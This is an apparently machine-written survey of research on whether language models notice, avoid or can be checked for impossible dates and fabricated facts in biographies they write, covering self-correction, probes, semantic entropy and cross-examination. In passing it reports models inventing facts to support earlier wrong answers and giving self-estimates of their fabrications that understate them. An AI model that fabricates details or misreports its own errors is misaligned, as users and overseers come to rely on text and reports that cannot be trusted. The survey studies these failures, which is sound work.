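Sadowski and Chudziak did not plant conflicting numbers, because readers may take a second figure as an update or an approximation. Readers may interpret a second birth year planted in a biography the same way.

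### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Editing can leave traces that reveal a planted error. Andrew (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, tested whether models decline to put two medical events in order when the evidence is missing. A Mistral model answered 58.9% of the questions, but none once a notice was added to the notes saying that information had been omitted. The notes were otherwise unchanged and often still contained the evidence, so the model had reacted to the notice.

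FlawedFictions could have a similar weakness, because models rewrote parts of the flawed stories, while the sound ones are well-known originals. Ahuja and colleagues tested this by using fully rewritten stories as the sound examples, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as before. Both did much worse when the sound examples were flawed stories with a passage added to explain the error. Humans had not checked those explanations, so some of the errors may have remained.

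Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. FlawedFictions excludes errors that the filtering model could not recognise when shown the changed lines and errors that most annotators rejected. The later acts also come from a version of the story in which the fact was different. A model writing a biography has its earlier sentences available, so its mistakes may be subtler, like the dragon's missing brothers. But a model that loses track of a long story might contradict itself more blatantly than an editor who changes one fact. *FLAWS* (2025), a collection of 713 errors that models planted in scientific papers, has a related problem, because its difficulty over time depends on both the models that plant the errors and the models that look for them.

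Studies of natural errors suggest that models also miss more of them in longer texts. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human expert had found 13 contradictions in papers about microbes and cancer. GPT-5 found one of them when given the full papers and 12 when given only the relevant material. It also found five that the expert had missed, and invented or misread two.

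A researcher who plants errors also has to think of each type in advance. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) compared a model with human reviewers on timelines drawn from 52 psychiatric notes. The model counted 602 temporal errors and the reviewers counted 608, but the model missed 169 of the 175 cases in which a timeline gave an event a more specific date than it should have. A test with only impossible dates would not have exposed this weakness.

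Few of the planted errors involve dates. Those in FlawedFictions mostly contradict facts about characters and events, and its October road example involves a season and a time of day, not a year. Yet Li and colleagues found that models writing long stories are especially prone to errors of fact and time. To measure recall for biographies, researchers would have to plant impossible dates, including multi-hop contradictions like the one in Roth's life.

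## Whether models notice impossible timelines in their own output

FlawedFictions and similar collections test models on errors that somebody else put into a text. When a model writes Edith Marlow's biography itself, it could deal with the impossible memoir at three points, each requiring a separate ability. It could avoid the error by dating the book before 1932, notice the error unprompted and add a correction such as "but she had died by then", or find the error later when a user asks it to check the biography.

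No published experiment seems to have measured how often a model spontaneously corrects an impossible date it has just written. The studies that involve dates ask models to role-play as dead people, describe dated facts or judge statements written by researchers. Evidence about spontaneous correction comes from arithmetic, logic puzzles, short questions about famous people and deliberately garbled sentences, so applying it to timelines is an inference.

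### How an early date commits a model

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from probabilities it calculates from all the text so far. Ordinary generation has no step that deletes a token. After "She died of pneumonia in January", the model has to produce a year, and if the woman is imaginary, it has no fact to base the year on. Once it has written "1932", it can only fit later sentences to that year, contradict it or write an explicit correction. Models that reason before answering can draft dates and change them before writing the answer.

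In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed how a model's initial wrong answer can lead to further errors. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, flight connections and American senators. When asked whether any senator for New Hampshire had studied at the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale, but in a new conversation it answered that Hale had gone to Bowdoin College. Both models began more than 95% of their answers with "yes" or "no", before any reasoning, and then supported wrong answers with invented facts. When asked about those facts separately, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

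Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question eliminated the errors about senators. On the other questions, the models still made some reasoning mistakes and usually built on them. The models are now old, and none of the questions concerned dates.

Snowballing tends to make a text more consistent, since the model invents Hale's education to agree with its earlier "yes". If a model dates Marlow's birth ten years too early, it may move her training and marriage to match, making the fabrication coherent. A contradiction appears when the later text doesn't fit the earlier date.

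*Beyond Known Facts* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to turn sets of dated facts into short descriptions. The researchers checked 50 descriptions that combined several facts and found 41 fully self-consistent. They had first tried the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which often got the order of events wrong. Both models received the dates in the prompt. Inventing dates and keeping them consistent over several pages is probably harder.

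### Models playing dead people

In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models playing a historical figure take account of when that figure died. They told four models to play 100 real people who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked each character who was president of the United States. Some questions gave the president's number, such as the 41st, and others gave a year, from 30 years before the character's death to 30 years after it. Since the character couldn't know what happened after their death, the researchers expected the models to answer every question about the character's lifetime and decline every later one.

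When asked about the years after the death of the character they were playing, Llama 3.1 8B abstained 18.7% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%, and Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1-nano less than 3%. Models often gave an answer even when they abstained, and Llama answered 93.8% of these questions. A model playing Marie Curie, who died in 1934, first said that it did not know the 46th president, then added, "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden," although Pierre Curie had died in 1906.

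To abstain at the right time, a model has to date the event, recall the character's year of death and compare the two. Claude's abstention rate rose gradually around the year of death, which Bai and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model has no precise boundary. However, the rate combines many characters, so it would also rise gradually if the model switched abruptly for each character but in slightly wrong years.

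The researchers then used linear probes to look for the boundary inside the models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a person is dead, from the numbers a model computes while processing a text. For Llama, the probe was nearly 100% accurate after the prompt "Tell me something about" the person, but only about 85% accurate after "You are" the person. Llama's answers declined similarly when it was asked directly whether the person was dead or alive, from 100% correct outside role play to 88.9% within it. Role play therefore seems to weaken the model's internal signal that the person is dead. Other probes, which predicted whether the person was alive in a given year, were less accurate the closer that year was to the death, with or without role play.

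One objection is that answering may be reasonable in a role-play. The original prompt did not tell the models to stay within the character's lifetime, and a conversation with a dead person is already impossible. Someone who asks Marilyn Monroe about a later president may want a correct answer in her manner of speaking. On this reading, Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano behaved sensibly, and we would expect a model playing a living speaker to show a weaker signal that the character is dead. Bai and colleagues accept that the right behaviour is an open question.

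But this objection doesn't explain why the answers also became less accurate. All four models named the presidents perfectly outside role play. In role play, the accuracy of the answers they gave fell by about 8 percentage points for every model except Claude, whose accuracy fell very little. When the researchers asked whether an artwork had appeared in a particular year, Llama's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 38.6%. Role play may therefore make dates less reliable in general, which matters for invented memoirs and diaries written in the first person.

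A biography usually states when its subject died, so the model doesn't have to recall the year. Bai and colleagues tested a similar case by giving the model the year of death and telling it to compare that with the year of the event. Llama's abstention rate on questions set after the death rose by 75.5 points, to about 94%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell by another 6.5 points. Because the model was told to compare the years, this tested only whether it could check when asked. In both versions, the user supplied the impossible situation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would notice one it had created itself.

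### Corrections that nobody asked for

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied models' own biographical errors. They asked models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". If a model named Hillary Clinton, they asked it separately where she was born. They kept only wrong answers that conflicted with the model's replies to the separate questions, then let the model continue writing after the wrong answer.

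Llama 3.1 8B retracted 25.8% of these answers, Olmo 2 7B 13.2% and Qwen2.5 7B 11.2%. When the question asked for a celebrity's child, the rates fell to 14.8%, 1.5% and 2.9%. Most retractions were justified, with a precision of 77% to 99%.

Yang and Jia also trained a probe to estimate whether a model was treating an answer as correct at that moment. The probe predicted retractions better than it predicted errors, so the models often seemed to treat a wrong answer as right while writing it, even though their answers to separate questions contradicted it. Pushing the internal state towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all their answers, right or wrong, partly because they wrote more. Llama normally stopped immediately after 74% of its answers about birthplaces and professions, but almost never did after the push. It often went on to state facts such as the person's birthplace,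 which could expose the conflict.

A long biography may therefore give a model more chances to correct itself than a one-line answer. But these models only had to compare an answer with a fact they knew, whereas Marlow's death and her memoir conflict only with each other. The study also left out reasoning models, which often retract answers.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, August 2026) tested whether models react when a program alters their answers as they write. Whenever a model produced the word "the", the program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. The 19 open-weight models, with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters, each answered 100 simple factual questions, once with each of 100 random words as the replacement and once with the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for false memories that many people share. Three of these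 models judged all the replies by majority vote.

Between 1% (Phi-4) and 46% (Qwen2.5-14B) of replies remarked on the odd word. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies said that a word had been replaced. The usual explanations were a typing error, a joke by the model or a mistake in the user's question. Most replies became incoherent or repetitive, or kept returning to the odd word, though 12% to 48% still contained the right answer. When asked for the capital of Australia, Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra" and then corrected itself to Canberra.

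Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is higher when a model has assigned a low probability to the token it produces:

surprisal = −ln(probability of the token)

In all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a replacement was higher than in the unaltered answer, by 0.06 to 0.54. The size of the increase did not predict whether the model commented. gpt-oss-20B had the largest increase and flagged 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B had an increase of only 0.18. A replacement can therefore disturb a model's predictions without being mentioned in the reply.

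The program replaced only the word "the", never a date, even in questions about the number of days in a year. Models would probably comment less often on a wrong year, because "1935" fits the grammar of a sentence about a book, while "scarf" does not fit in place of "the". But the benchmark may underestimate the models' ability to comment, because the program kept replacing words in their comments as they tried to write them. Cetoli did not test the largest commercial models.

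Models can also be less likely to correct a user's error when they are given an ordinary task. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) found that routine requests suppressed factual corrections in eight models, at rates from 19% to 90%, and reports that the models still registered the errors internally. It attributes the missing corrections to a shift of attention from the error to the task. This explanation would also fit the tax experiment, in which most models calculated an amount from contradictory facts.

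### The same error from a different source

A model might leave an error alone because it can't recognise it, or because it doesn't check its own text. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The "self-correction blind spot" compares how often the model then reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

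For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Most tests used arithmetic and mathematics, but the average was similar (62.8%) for logic puzzles and object tracking.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often correct the error but didn't do so without a prompt. Tsui traces this to training data. Typical training examples for ordinary chat models contain no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on", while typical examples from two large collections for reasoning models contain dozens.

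The main experiments used planted errors, but Tsui also collected errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected. When he presented these as the user's errors, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to catch many of the others. Spotting a contradiction between two dates takes little knowledge beyond subtraction, so models might do better at it, but Tsui did not test this.

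*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) included a task closer to timelines. The models received statements about the order of five items, along with a wrong claim about two items that were not next to each other. As with a multi-hop contradiction, the model had to combine several statements to see the error. The wrong claim appeared either only in the model's earlier reasoning or also in a separate message that looked like it came from the user, a tool or a memory file. In every version, the researchers told the model to check for errors.

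Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B did not explicitly reject a wrong claim in any of 30 puzzles when it appeared only in their own reasoning. When the claim also appeared as a user's message, they rejected it in 80% and 93% of puzzles, respectively. Some of this gain probably came from singling out the claim. In a further mathematics test, Chen and colleagues found that setting the claim apart with brackets or tags also helped, even when it wasn't attributed to someone else. The gains were smaller for models that already did well. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model, rejected 77% of wrong claims in its own mathematical reasoning, and changing the source made no significant difference.

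Many models reached the right final answer without mentioning the wrong claim. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same in several DeepSeek-R1 models, which solved 55% to 78% of simple mathematics problems correctly while leaving a planted error in their reasoning. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases, whereas Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7%. Silent correction is enough for a calculation, where only the final answer matters, but an impossible date in a biography stays in the text unless the model says it is wrong.

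Reasoning models may also be better at finding errors that don't stand out. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow a visible problem, such as a failed check, from those that begin when the model rechecks an earlier step even though nothing looks wrong. Reasoning models consistently made the second kind of correction, which ordinary models rarely made. Catching two conflicting dates that are pages apart in a biography requires this second kind, because neither date looks wrong on its own.

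### Asking a model to check itself

Models can recognise many impossible dates when asked. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) gave GPT-4.1 statements linking American presidents to events and asked whether each was chronologically possible. The model was more than 90% accurate, though it made more mistakes when several lifetimes had to overlap.

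GPT-4.1 was much worse at building a complete timeline. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman first confirmed that it could give the year of each event. It then put five twentieth-century events in exactly the right order in 45% of trials, ten events in 10% and twenty events in none. GPT-5 made no ordering errors at any list length with medium or high reasoning effort, so this weakness may matter less for recent reasoning models. The researchers supplied all the statements and events, so their results don't show how well a model checks its own writing.

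In *The Personalization Mirage* (August 2026), Sun, Zhang and Sheng asked models to check their own writing for unsupported details, though not for impossible dates. They gave 12 models three facts about an imaginary user and six tasks, such as writing a dating profile or describing the user's apartment. Each model then listed its claims about the user and marked which were stereotypes or fabrications. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the claims independently. On a sample of 400, it agreed with a human 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence.

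By this judgment, between 35% and 49% of each model's claims were stereotyped or fabricated. The models' own estimates varied much more:

| Model | Unsupported claims, own estimate | Unsupported claims, judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

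Across all 12 models, those that reported fewer inventions tended to have more of them (a rank correlation of −0.60). With so few models, the 95% interval is wide, from −0.90 to +0.06. The result also depends on the two weak models at the top of the table, and without them the correlation calculated from the published figures is only −0.33. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models apply different standards when they label their own claims, which is a good reason not to choose a model by its own estimate.

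A model's estimates are more useful for comparing its own responses with each other. The researchers tested whether these estimates could separate a model's more heavily invented responses from the rest. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen response from the more heavily invented half gets a higher estimate than one from the other half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus, and nine of the 12 models scored above 0.75. An editor with a hundred biographies by one model could therefore use that model's estimates to decide which to investigate first.

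Sun and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which models updated profiles of two imaginary users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the user described visiting a big city for the first time for fun. The researchers found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because a later message contradicted it. But the models had instructions to keep earlier entries, so the pilot probably understates their willingness to revise.

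### Internal signals of impossibility

Murakami's Nobel Prize is false but possible, whereas Marlow's 1935 memoir is impossible. If models represent this difference internally, a program might be able to use it to detect an impossible date even when the model's text doesn't mention that the date is impossible.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, found internal signals for several degrees of possibility, such as chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) and "yesterday" (inconceivable). In models with at least 2 billion parameters, simple directions in the internal state separated these categories, including in sentences from other studies. These directions usually worked at least as well as the probability the model assigned to the sentence. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, showed that probability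 can be a poor guide. Under some conditions, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo assigned a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer", probably because brakes have more to do with cars.

Both studies compare impossible events with unlikely ones, not with ordinary false claims, so they give only indirect evidence that a model separates the impossible from the merely false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third category to true and false, for statements that a model has too little information to accept or reject. The claim that Marlow was born in Leeds would fall into this category. A signal for falsehood might therefore miss her whole biography, including the memoir, which a signal for impossibility could still catch. The same study found that common linear classifiers do not reliably capture whether a statement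 is true.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied impossible problems in mathematics and programming, such as calculating the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single internal direction separated impossible problems from similar solvable ones before the model had written anything, with an average AUROC of 0.939. The models often answered the impossible problems anyway. This direction was almost unrelated to the one that controls refusals of harmful requests (an average cosine of 0.087, where 1 would mean the same direction). Strengthening or weakening the impossibility signal changed how often the models treated a problem as invalid, most clearly in Mistral 7B. Training to refuse harmful requests doesn't seem to use this signal.

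Du and Hu limit their main conclusions to problems with formal rules. Dates follow such rules too, but a biography may spread an impossibility over several pages, unlike a short mathematics problem. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) tested one small model, Gemma 3 4B, on contradictions in ordinary language. A probe separated coherent statements from contradictions, paradoxes and unresolved puzzles with a balanced accuracy of 0.79. There were only 85 statements, and Lee had written all the coherent ones as controls, so the probe may have partly learned other differences between the controls and the rest.

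Bai and colleagues tested dates, which none of these five studies did. Their probes were least accurate just before and after a death, the period in which Marlow's memoir falls.

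## Comparing repeated answers and questioning a model about its story

With the memoir's date changed to 1925, Edith Marlow's biography contains no contradiction for a solver to find. But a checker can still question the model that wrote it. If the checker asks for Marlow's birth year in two new conversations, the model may answer 1871 in one and 1868 in the other. A model that has learned about a real person will usually repeat the right year, but a year it made up can change from one conversation to the next.

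The checker has to leave the biography out of these new conversations, because otherwise the model can copy the year from the text and every answer will agree. Without the text, the model may reply that it has never heard of Marlow. That is a reason for suspicion, though models also fail to recognise many real people.

### Two versions of the same sentence

In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) tested claims by having a model write each one twice. One example is a description of William T. Freeman, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

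1. ChatGPT wrote the description, which gave Freeman's date of birth as 15 August 1955.
2. A small program split that claim into three parts: "he", "was born" and the date.
3. ChatGPT received the start of the description and the first two parts, and had to write a sentence supplying the third. It wrote that Freeman was born in 1960.
4. ChatGPT compared the two sentences, explained whether they contradicted each other and answered yes.
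5. It then rewrote the original sentence without the conflicting detail, so that it said only that Freeman was born in the United States.

According to Wikipedia, Freeman was born in 1957, so both dates were wrong. Both sentences were also wrong in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs, so deleting the detail is safer than choosing between the two versions. But removing a birth date leaves less information for a timeline check, so it makes sense to test the timeline before deleting anything.

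The researchers applied the method to 360 descriptions by four models. The method produced a contradiction for 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, 17.7% of ChatGPT's, 19.0% of Llama 2 70B's and 22.9% of Vicuna-13B's. As the judge in step 4, ChatGPT found 80% to 89% of these contradictions, with a precision of 73% to 84%. This recall covers only contradictions that the second sentence had exposed. If a model wrote the same false date twice, the pair did not count as a contradiction.

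For 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions, the researchers could not settle the facts from Wikipedia or a web search. An internal check is most useful in such cases. Detection used about 79 times as many tokens as writing the description, which cost four cents at 2023 prices.

The method compares only sentences written for the same place in the text. It would miss the conflict between Marlow's death in 1932 and a 1935 memoir unless the model gave a different date for one of them. A timeline check finds conflicts between different claims, so the two methods complement each other.

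### Many answers to one question

Other methods, such as SelfCheckGPT, collect more than two versions. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists SelfCheckGPT among the methods based on repeated sampling. The model writes a biography and then several more in response to the same request. For each sentence in the first biography, a program judges whether each of the others supports it. If the first version says that Marlow married a surgeon and most of the others give her a different husband or none, the sentence gets a high suspicion score.

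Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers to one question are spread. A program groups answers that mean the same thing, calculates the share p of answers in each group, and adds up

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p.

Suppose a model gives Marlow's birth year in ten new conversations, answering 1871 four times, 1868 three times, 1874 twice and 1880 once. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which contribute 0.529, 0.521, 0.464 and 0.332 bits to a total entropy of 1.85 bits. Ten different years would give 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers. Ten identical years would give 0 bits, even if the year were false.

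In the same example, comparing only one pair of sentences can miss the variation. Suppose the biography's birth year varies as these ten answers do, and the second sentence always gives the most common year, 1871. The two sentences will then agree 40% of the time, and in those cases the checker will find nothing wrong.

Grouping answers by meaning can mishandle dates. The usual rule puts two answers in one group only if each implies the other. "March 1871" implies "1871" but not the reverse, so a strict program would separate two answers that could both be true. Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. An even split between 1871 and 1872 gives 1 bit, as does one between 1871 and 1971, although the first could reflect a vague memory of a real person. Converting the answers to date ranges and measuring the gaps between them would solve both problems.

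### Wrong answers that never change

In *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within*, Lee, Hsu and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 which top-ranked tennis player is the child of Melanie Molitor. The right answer is Martina Hingis, but the model answered Serena Williams ten times out of ten. The entropy of those answers is 0, the same as it would be if all ten were correct.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer that a model keeps repeating a self-consistent error. They collected a model's most likely answer to a question, then sampled 15 more with some randomness. They classed an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing, and as inconsistent if the most likely answer was wrong but the samples varied.

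Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated questioning therefore misses a larger share of the remaining errors as models grow. The questions had known answers, and Tan and colleagues suggest that widespread misconceptions in the training data may be one cause of the self-consistent errors. No such misconception exists about Marlow, so a model may be less likely to make a self-consistent error about her birth year.

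The researchers then tested how well semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones in four models. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors but only between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy by definition, while some correct answers vary. The method therefore tends to rank those correct answers as more suspicious than the errors.

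That result follows largely from the definition, but other detectors also did worse. One of them, a classifier trained on the models' internal states, does not compare answers. Its AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions fell from 0.92 for inconsistent errors to 0.79 for self-consistent ones.

A second model can help catch errors that the first repeats consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a classifier that reads the second model's internal states improved detection of self-consistent errors in all four models. A user without access to internal states could ask two models from different companies when Marlow was born. If each model keeps giving the same year but the two models' years differ, at least one model is wrong. This goes slightly beyond an internal check, because it also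 draws on the second model's factual knowledge.

### Results for people who never existed

Lee and colleagues also tested both sampling methods on biographies of invented people. The table shows how many of these each method flagged, and how many it flagged among the accounts of real people that the researchers had classed as faithful.

| Model that wrote the text | Invented people flagged: SelfCheckGPT | Invented people flagged: semantic entropy | False alarms: SelfCheckGPT | False alarms: semantic entropy |
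|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 50.8% | 87.7% | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.2% | 97.7% | 12.6% | 26.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.6% | 92.2% | 6.3% | 21.9% |

Semantic entropy's results are encouraging because the method can catch fabricated biographies that do not contradict themselves. Even when a fabrication passes every test of its dates, the model may give different facts when asked again. But the false alarms are a serious drawback. If one biography in ten were invented and the rest were faithful, only 29% of the alarms for Llama 3 would be correct.

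Lee and colleagues attribute SelfCheckGPT's poor results to models repeating their fabrications. That can't be the whole explanation, since semantic entropy also depends on disagreement between answers and flagged most of the invented biographies. The way SelfCheckGPT compares answers, or the threshold for flagging them, may be partly responsible. SelfCheckGPT did better on inaccurate accounts of real people, flagging 92% to 98% of them, while semantic entropy flagged 61% to 84%.

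The researchers' own method, SHINE, adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the names in the question and measures how much the probabilities of the words in the answer change. The change should be large if the model has learned facts about Marlow and small if it is producing a generic nurse's life. SHINE flagged 95% to 99% of the invented biographies and wrongly flagged 11% to 20% of the faithful accounts. It requires access to the model's internals and labelled examples to set its thresholds, so an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot cannot run it.

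All three models are small and old. The researchers wanted to include Qwen2.5-7B, but it declined to answer so many questions about nonexistent things that they could not collect enough fabrications. More recent models may invent fewer people when asked directly, though requests for a story or a sample biography still encourage them to make people up.

### Asking about something else

A checker can also ask about details that the original text left out. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried this on invented books and papers in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*. Each model produced 1,000 titles on computer science topics, and the researchers counted a title as invented if an exact Bing search found nothing. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles and Llama 2 13B invented 76.7%.

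Each model then answered two kinds of question about the titles it had generated. For a direct question, whether the work existed, the score was the share of yes answers out of ten. For the indirect question, who wrote the work, the model answered in three separate conversations and then estimated how much the three author lists overlapped. Indirect questions worked better for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B. For GPT-4, the two approaches were about equal, with an AUROC of 0.878 for the indirect question and 0.887 for the best direct one. Combining them gave the best results for every model.

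Some invented references passed because their titles suggested an obvious author. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. A real paper could also fail because the model hadn't memorized its authors.

The same could happen with Marlow. A model asked where an English nurse of her generation trained might often name St Thomas' Hospital in London, the home of Florence Nightingale's school. If it did so 80% of the time, three separate answers would all name St Thomas' about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). A question with many equally plausible answers, such as the name of the ward sister at Amiens, is a better test. But a real biographer might not know that name either, so the checker should choose details that a well-informed source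 would have.

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had a second model, the examiner, choose the questions, as in the cross-examination of a witness. The examiner receives a claim, writes questions about it, and reads the answers. It can ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds before deciding whether the claim is correct. In one case, a model claimed that Hera was the Greek god of marriage. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the model answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

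The same model can answer questions and then, with different instructions, examine its own answers. GPT-3 examined each of its answers to factual questions three times, and the majority result decided whether to flag the answer as false. This method caught 71% to 78% of the false claims across four sets of questions, and 79% to 83% of the claims it flagged were false. Asking "Are you sure?" caught only 18% to 23% of the false claims.

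The cross-examinations failed when the witness gave false answers that supported each other. The researchers read 96 transcripts and found wrong answers to intermediate questions in about 80% of the cases in which the examiner accepted a false claim. In one case, the witness had claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. Under questioning, it repeated the claim and added that three edges meet at each corner. An octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each, but the two wrong answers were consistent with each other because both are true of a cube.

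Agrawal's and Cohen's experiments used models that are now obsolete, but Tan's later results suggest that larger models still repeat false answers. A model could also repeat false details about an invented life if the examiner left the biography in the conversation, since it could base each new answer on its earlier ones.

### Before and after, forward and backward

Some pairs of questions have answers that constrain each other. If a model says that a couple married after they moved to Maine, it should deny that they married before they moved. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, used such pairs to improve answers about the order of events in short passages. The model writes the opposite question, answers it, and then uses that question and answer to reconsider the original question.

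The evaluation measured the share of question groups in which the model got at least one answer wrong. On questions about the order of two events, the method reduced this share from 20.1% to 8.0% for GPT-4o and from 57.6% to 32.7% for Llama 3 8B. Having GPT-4o answer the original question 40 times and taking the most common answer reduced it only to 14.7%, so the opposite question seems to help more than repetition. Using more than one opposite question made the results worse.

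Kim and Hwang's "inconsistency" measure requires an answer key. Suppose the couple married after the move, but the model answers yes to "before" and no to "after". The two answers are consistent with each other, but the measure counts them as inconsistent because both are wrong. A check without an answer key would accept them.

Such a checker also needs carefully chosen questions. Answering yes to both questions is a contradiction only if the event happened once, since Marlow could have lived in Leeds both before and after the war. Answering no to both may be correct if the periods overlap, as with her work near Amiens, which took place during the war.

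The method helped little when the questions contained specific years. On one set of questions about dated events, it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 40% to 41%, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised it to 43.3%. The method may therefore suit a memoir with few dates better than a biography with many.

Questions can also run forward or backward in time. *Temporally Consistent Factuality Probing for Large Language Models* (Bajpai, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TeCFaP, a test in which models complete sentences about sequences such as a band's albums. A forward question asks which album Linkin Park released just after *Hybrid Theory* (the answer is *Meteora*), and a backward question asks which one came just before *Meteora*. The test includes eight wordings for each direction and 66 kinds of sequence.

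The results show that a model can answer consistently and still be almost always wrong. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was the most consistent of the six models. It gave matching answers to 63.5% of pairs of differently worded forward questions, but its accuracy was only 0.37%. All six were early open models given no examples to guide them, so their low accuracy is weak evidence about current models.

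TeCFaP's consistency score compares different wordings of a question in one direction. It doesn't test whether the forward and backward answers agree, although the questions would allow this. For Marlow, a checker could ask in one conversation whom she married in 1898 and in another when she married Thomas Hale. A model that invents each answer separately has to guess both the man and the year correctly to pass.

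### Fifty questions for an imaginary person

In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) questioned persona agents, chatbots that play a particular person and sometimes replace human participants in research. They based their method on a 1954 CIA report about the Hungarian secret police, who exposed false identities by asking connected questions, confronting suspects with outside facts and making them repeat their stories.

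Each session begins with ten questions about topics such as age, work and family. Forty more follow, each based on what the agent has already said. If the agent claims to have taught a course last semester, for example, the next question may be what the course's exact code was. GPT-5 writes the questions, and a web search checks named places and organisations. After the 50 questions, the agent has to answer the first ten again. Gemini 2.5 Flash then looks for contradictions in the transcript.

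The researchers tested ten personas from each of eight groups. Five groups ran on Gemini 3 Flash with written profiles, two used specially trained models, and one came from the commercial service Character.ai. For comparison, 63 real people answered questions about themselves following the same procedure.

In one case, a persona gave its spouse's name as it appeared on the marriage certificate. It later said that this person had died on 26 October 2004, and then that the date on the certificate was 27 June 2018. This is a multi-hop contradiction because the two dates conflict only when combined with the first statement, which identifies the dead person as the spouse on the certificate. Without that statement, the persona could have been widowed in 2004 and remarried in 2018. With the rule that both partners must be alive at a wedding, the limits add up to 2004 + 0 − 2018 = −14, so no timeline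 fits.

The researchers calculated what share of the answers after the first useful one did not contradict anything the person had said earlier. They also measured cooperativeness, the share of questions that received a substantive answer. Their internal consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Group | Non-contradiction | Cooperativeness | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
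| Twin 2K 500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Li et al. personas | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
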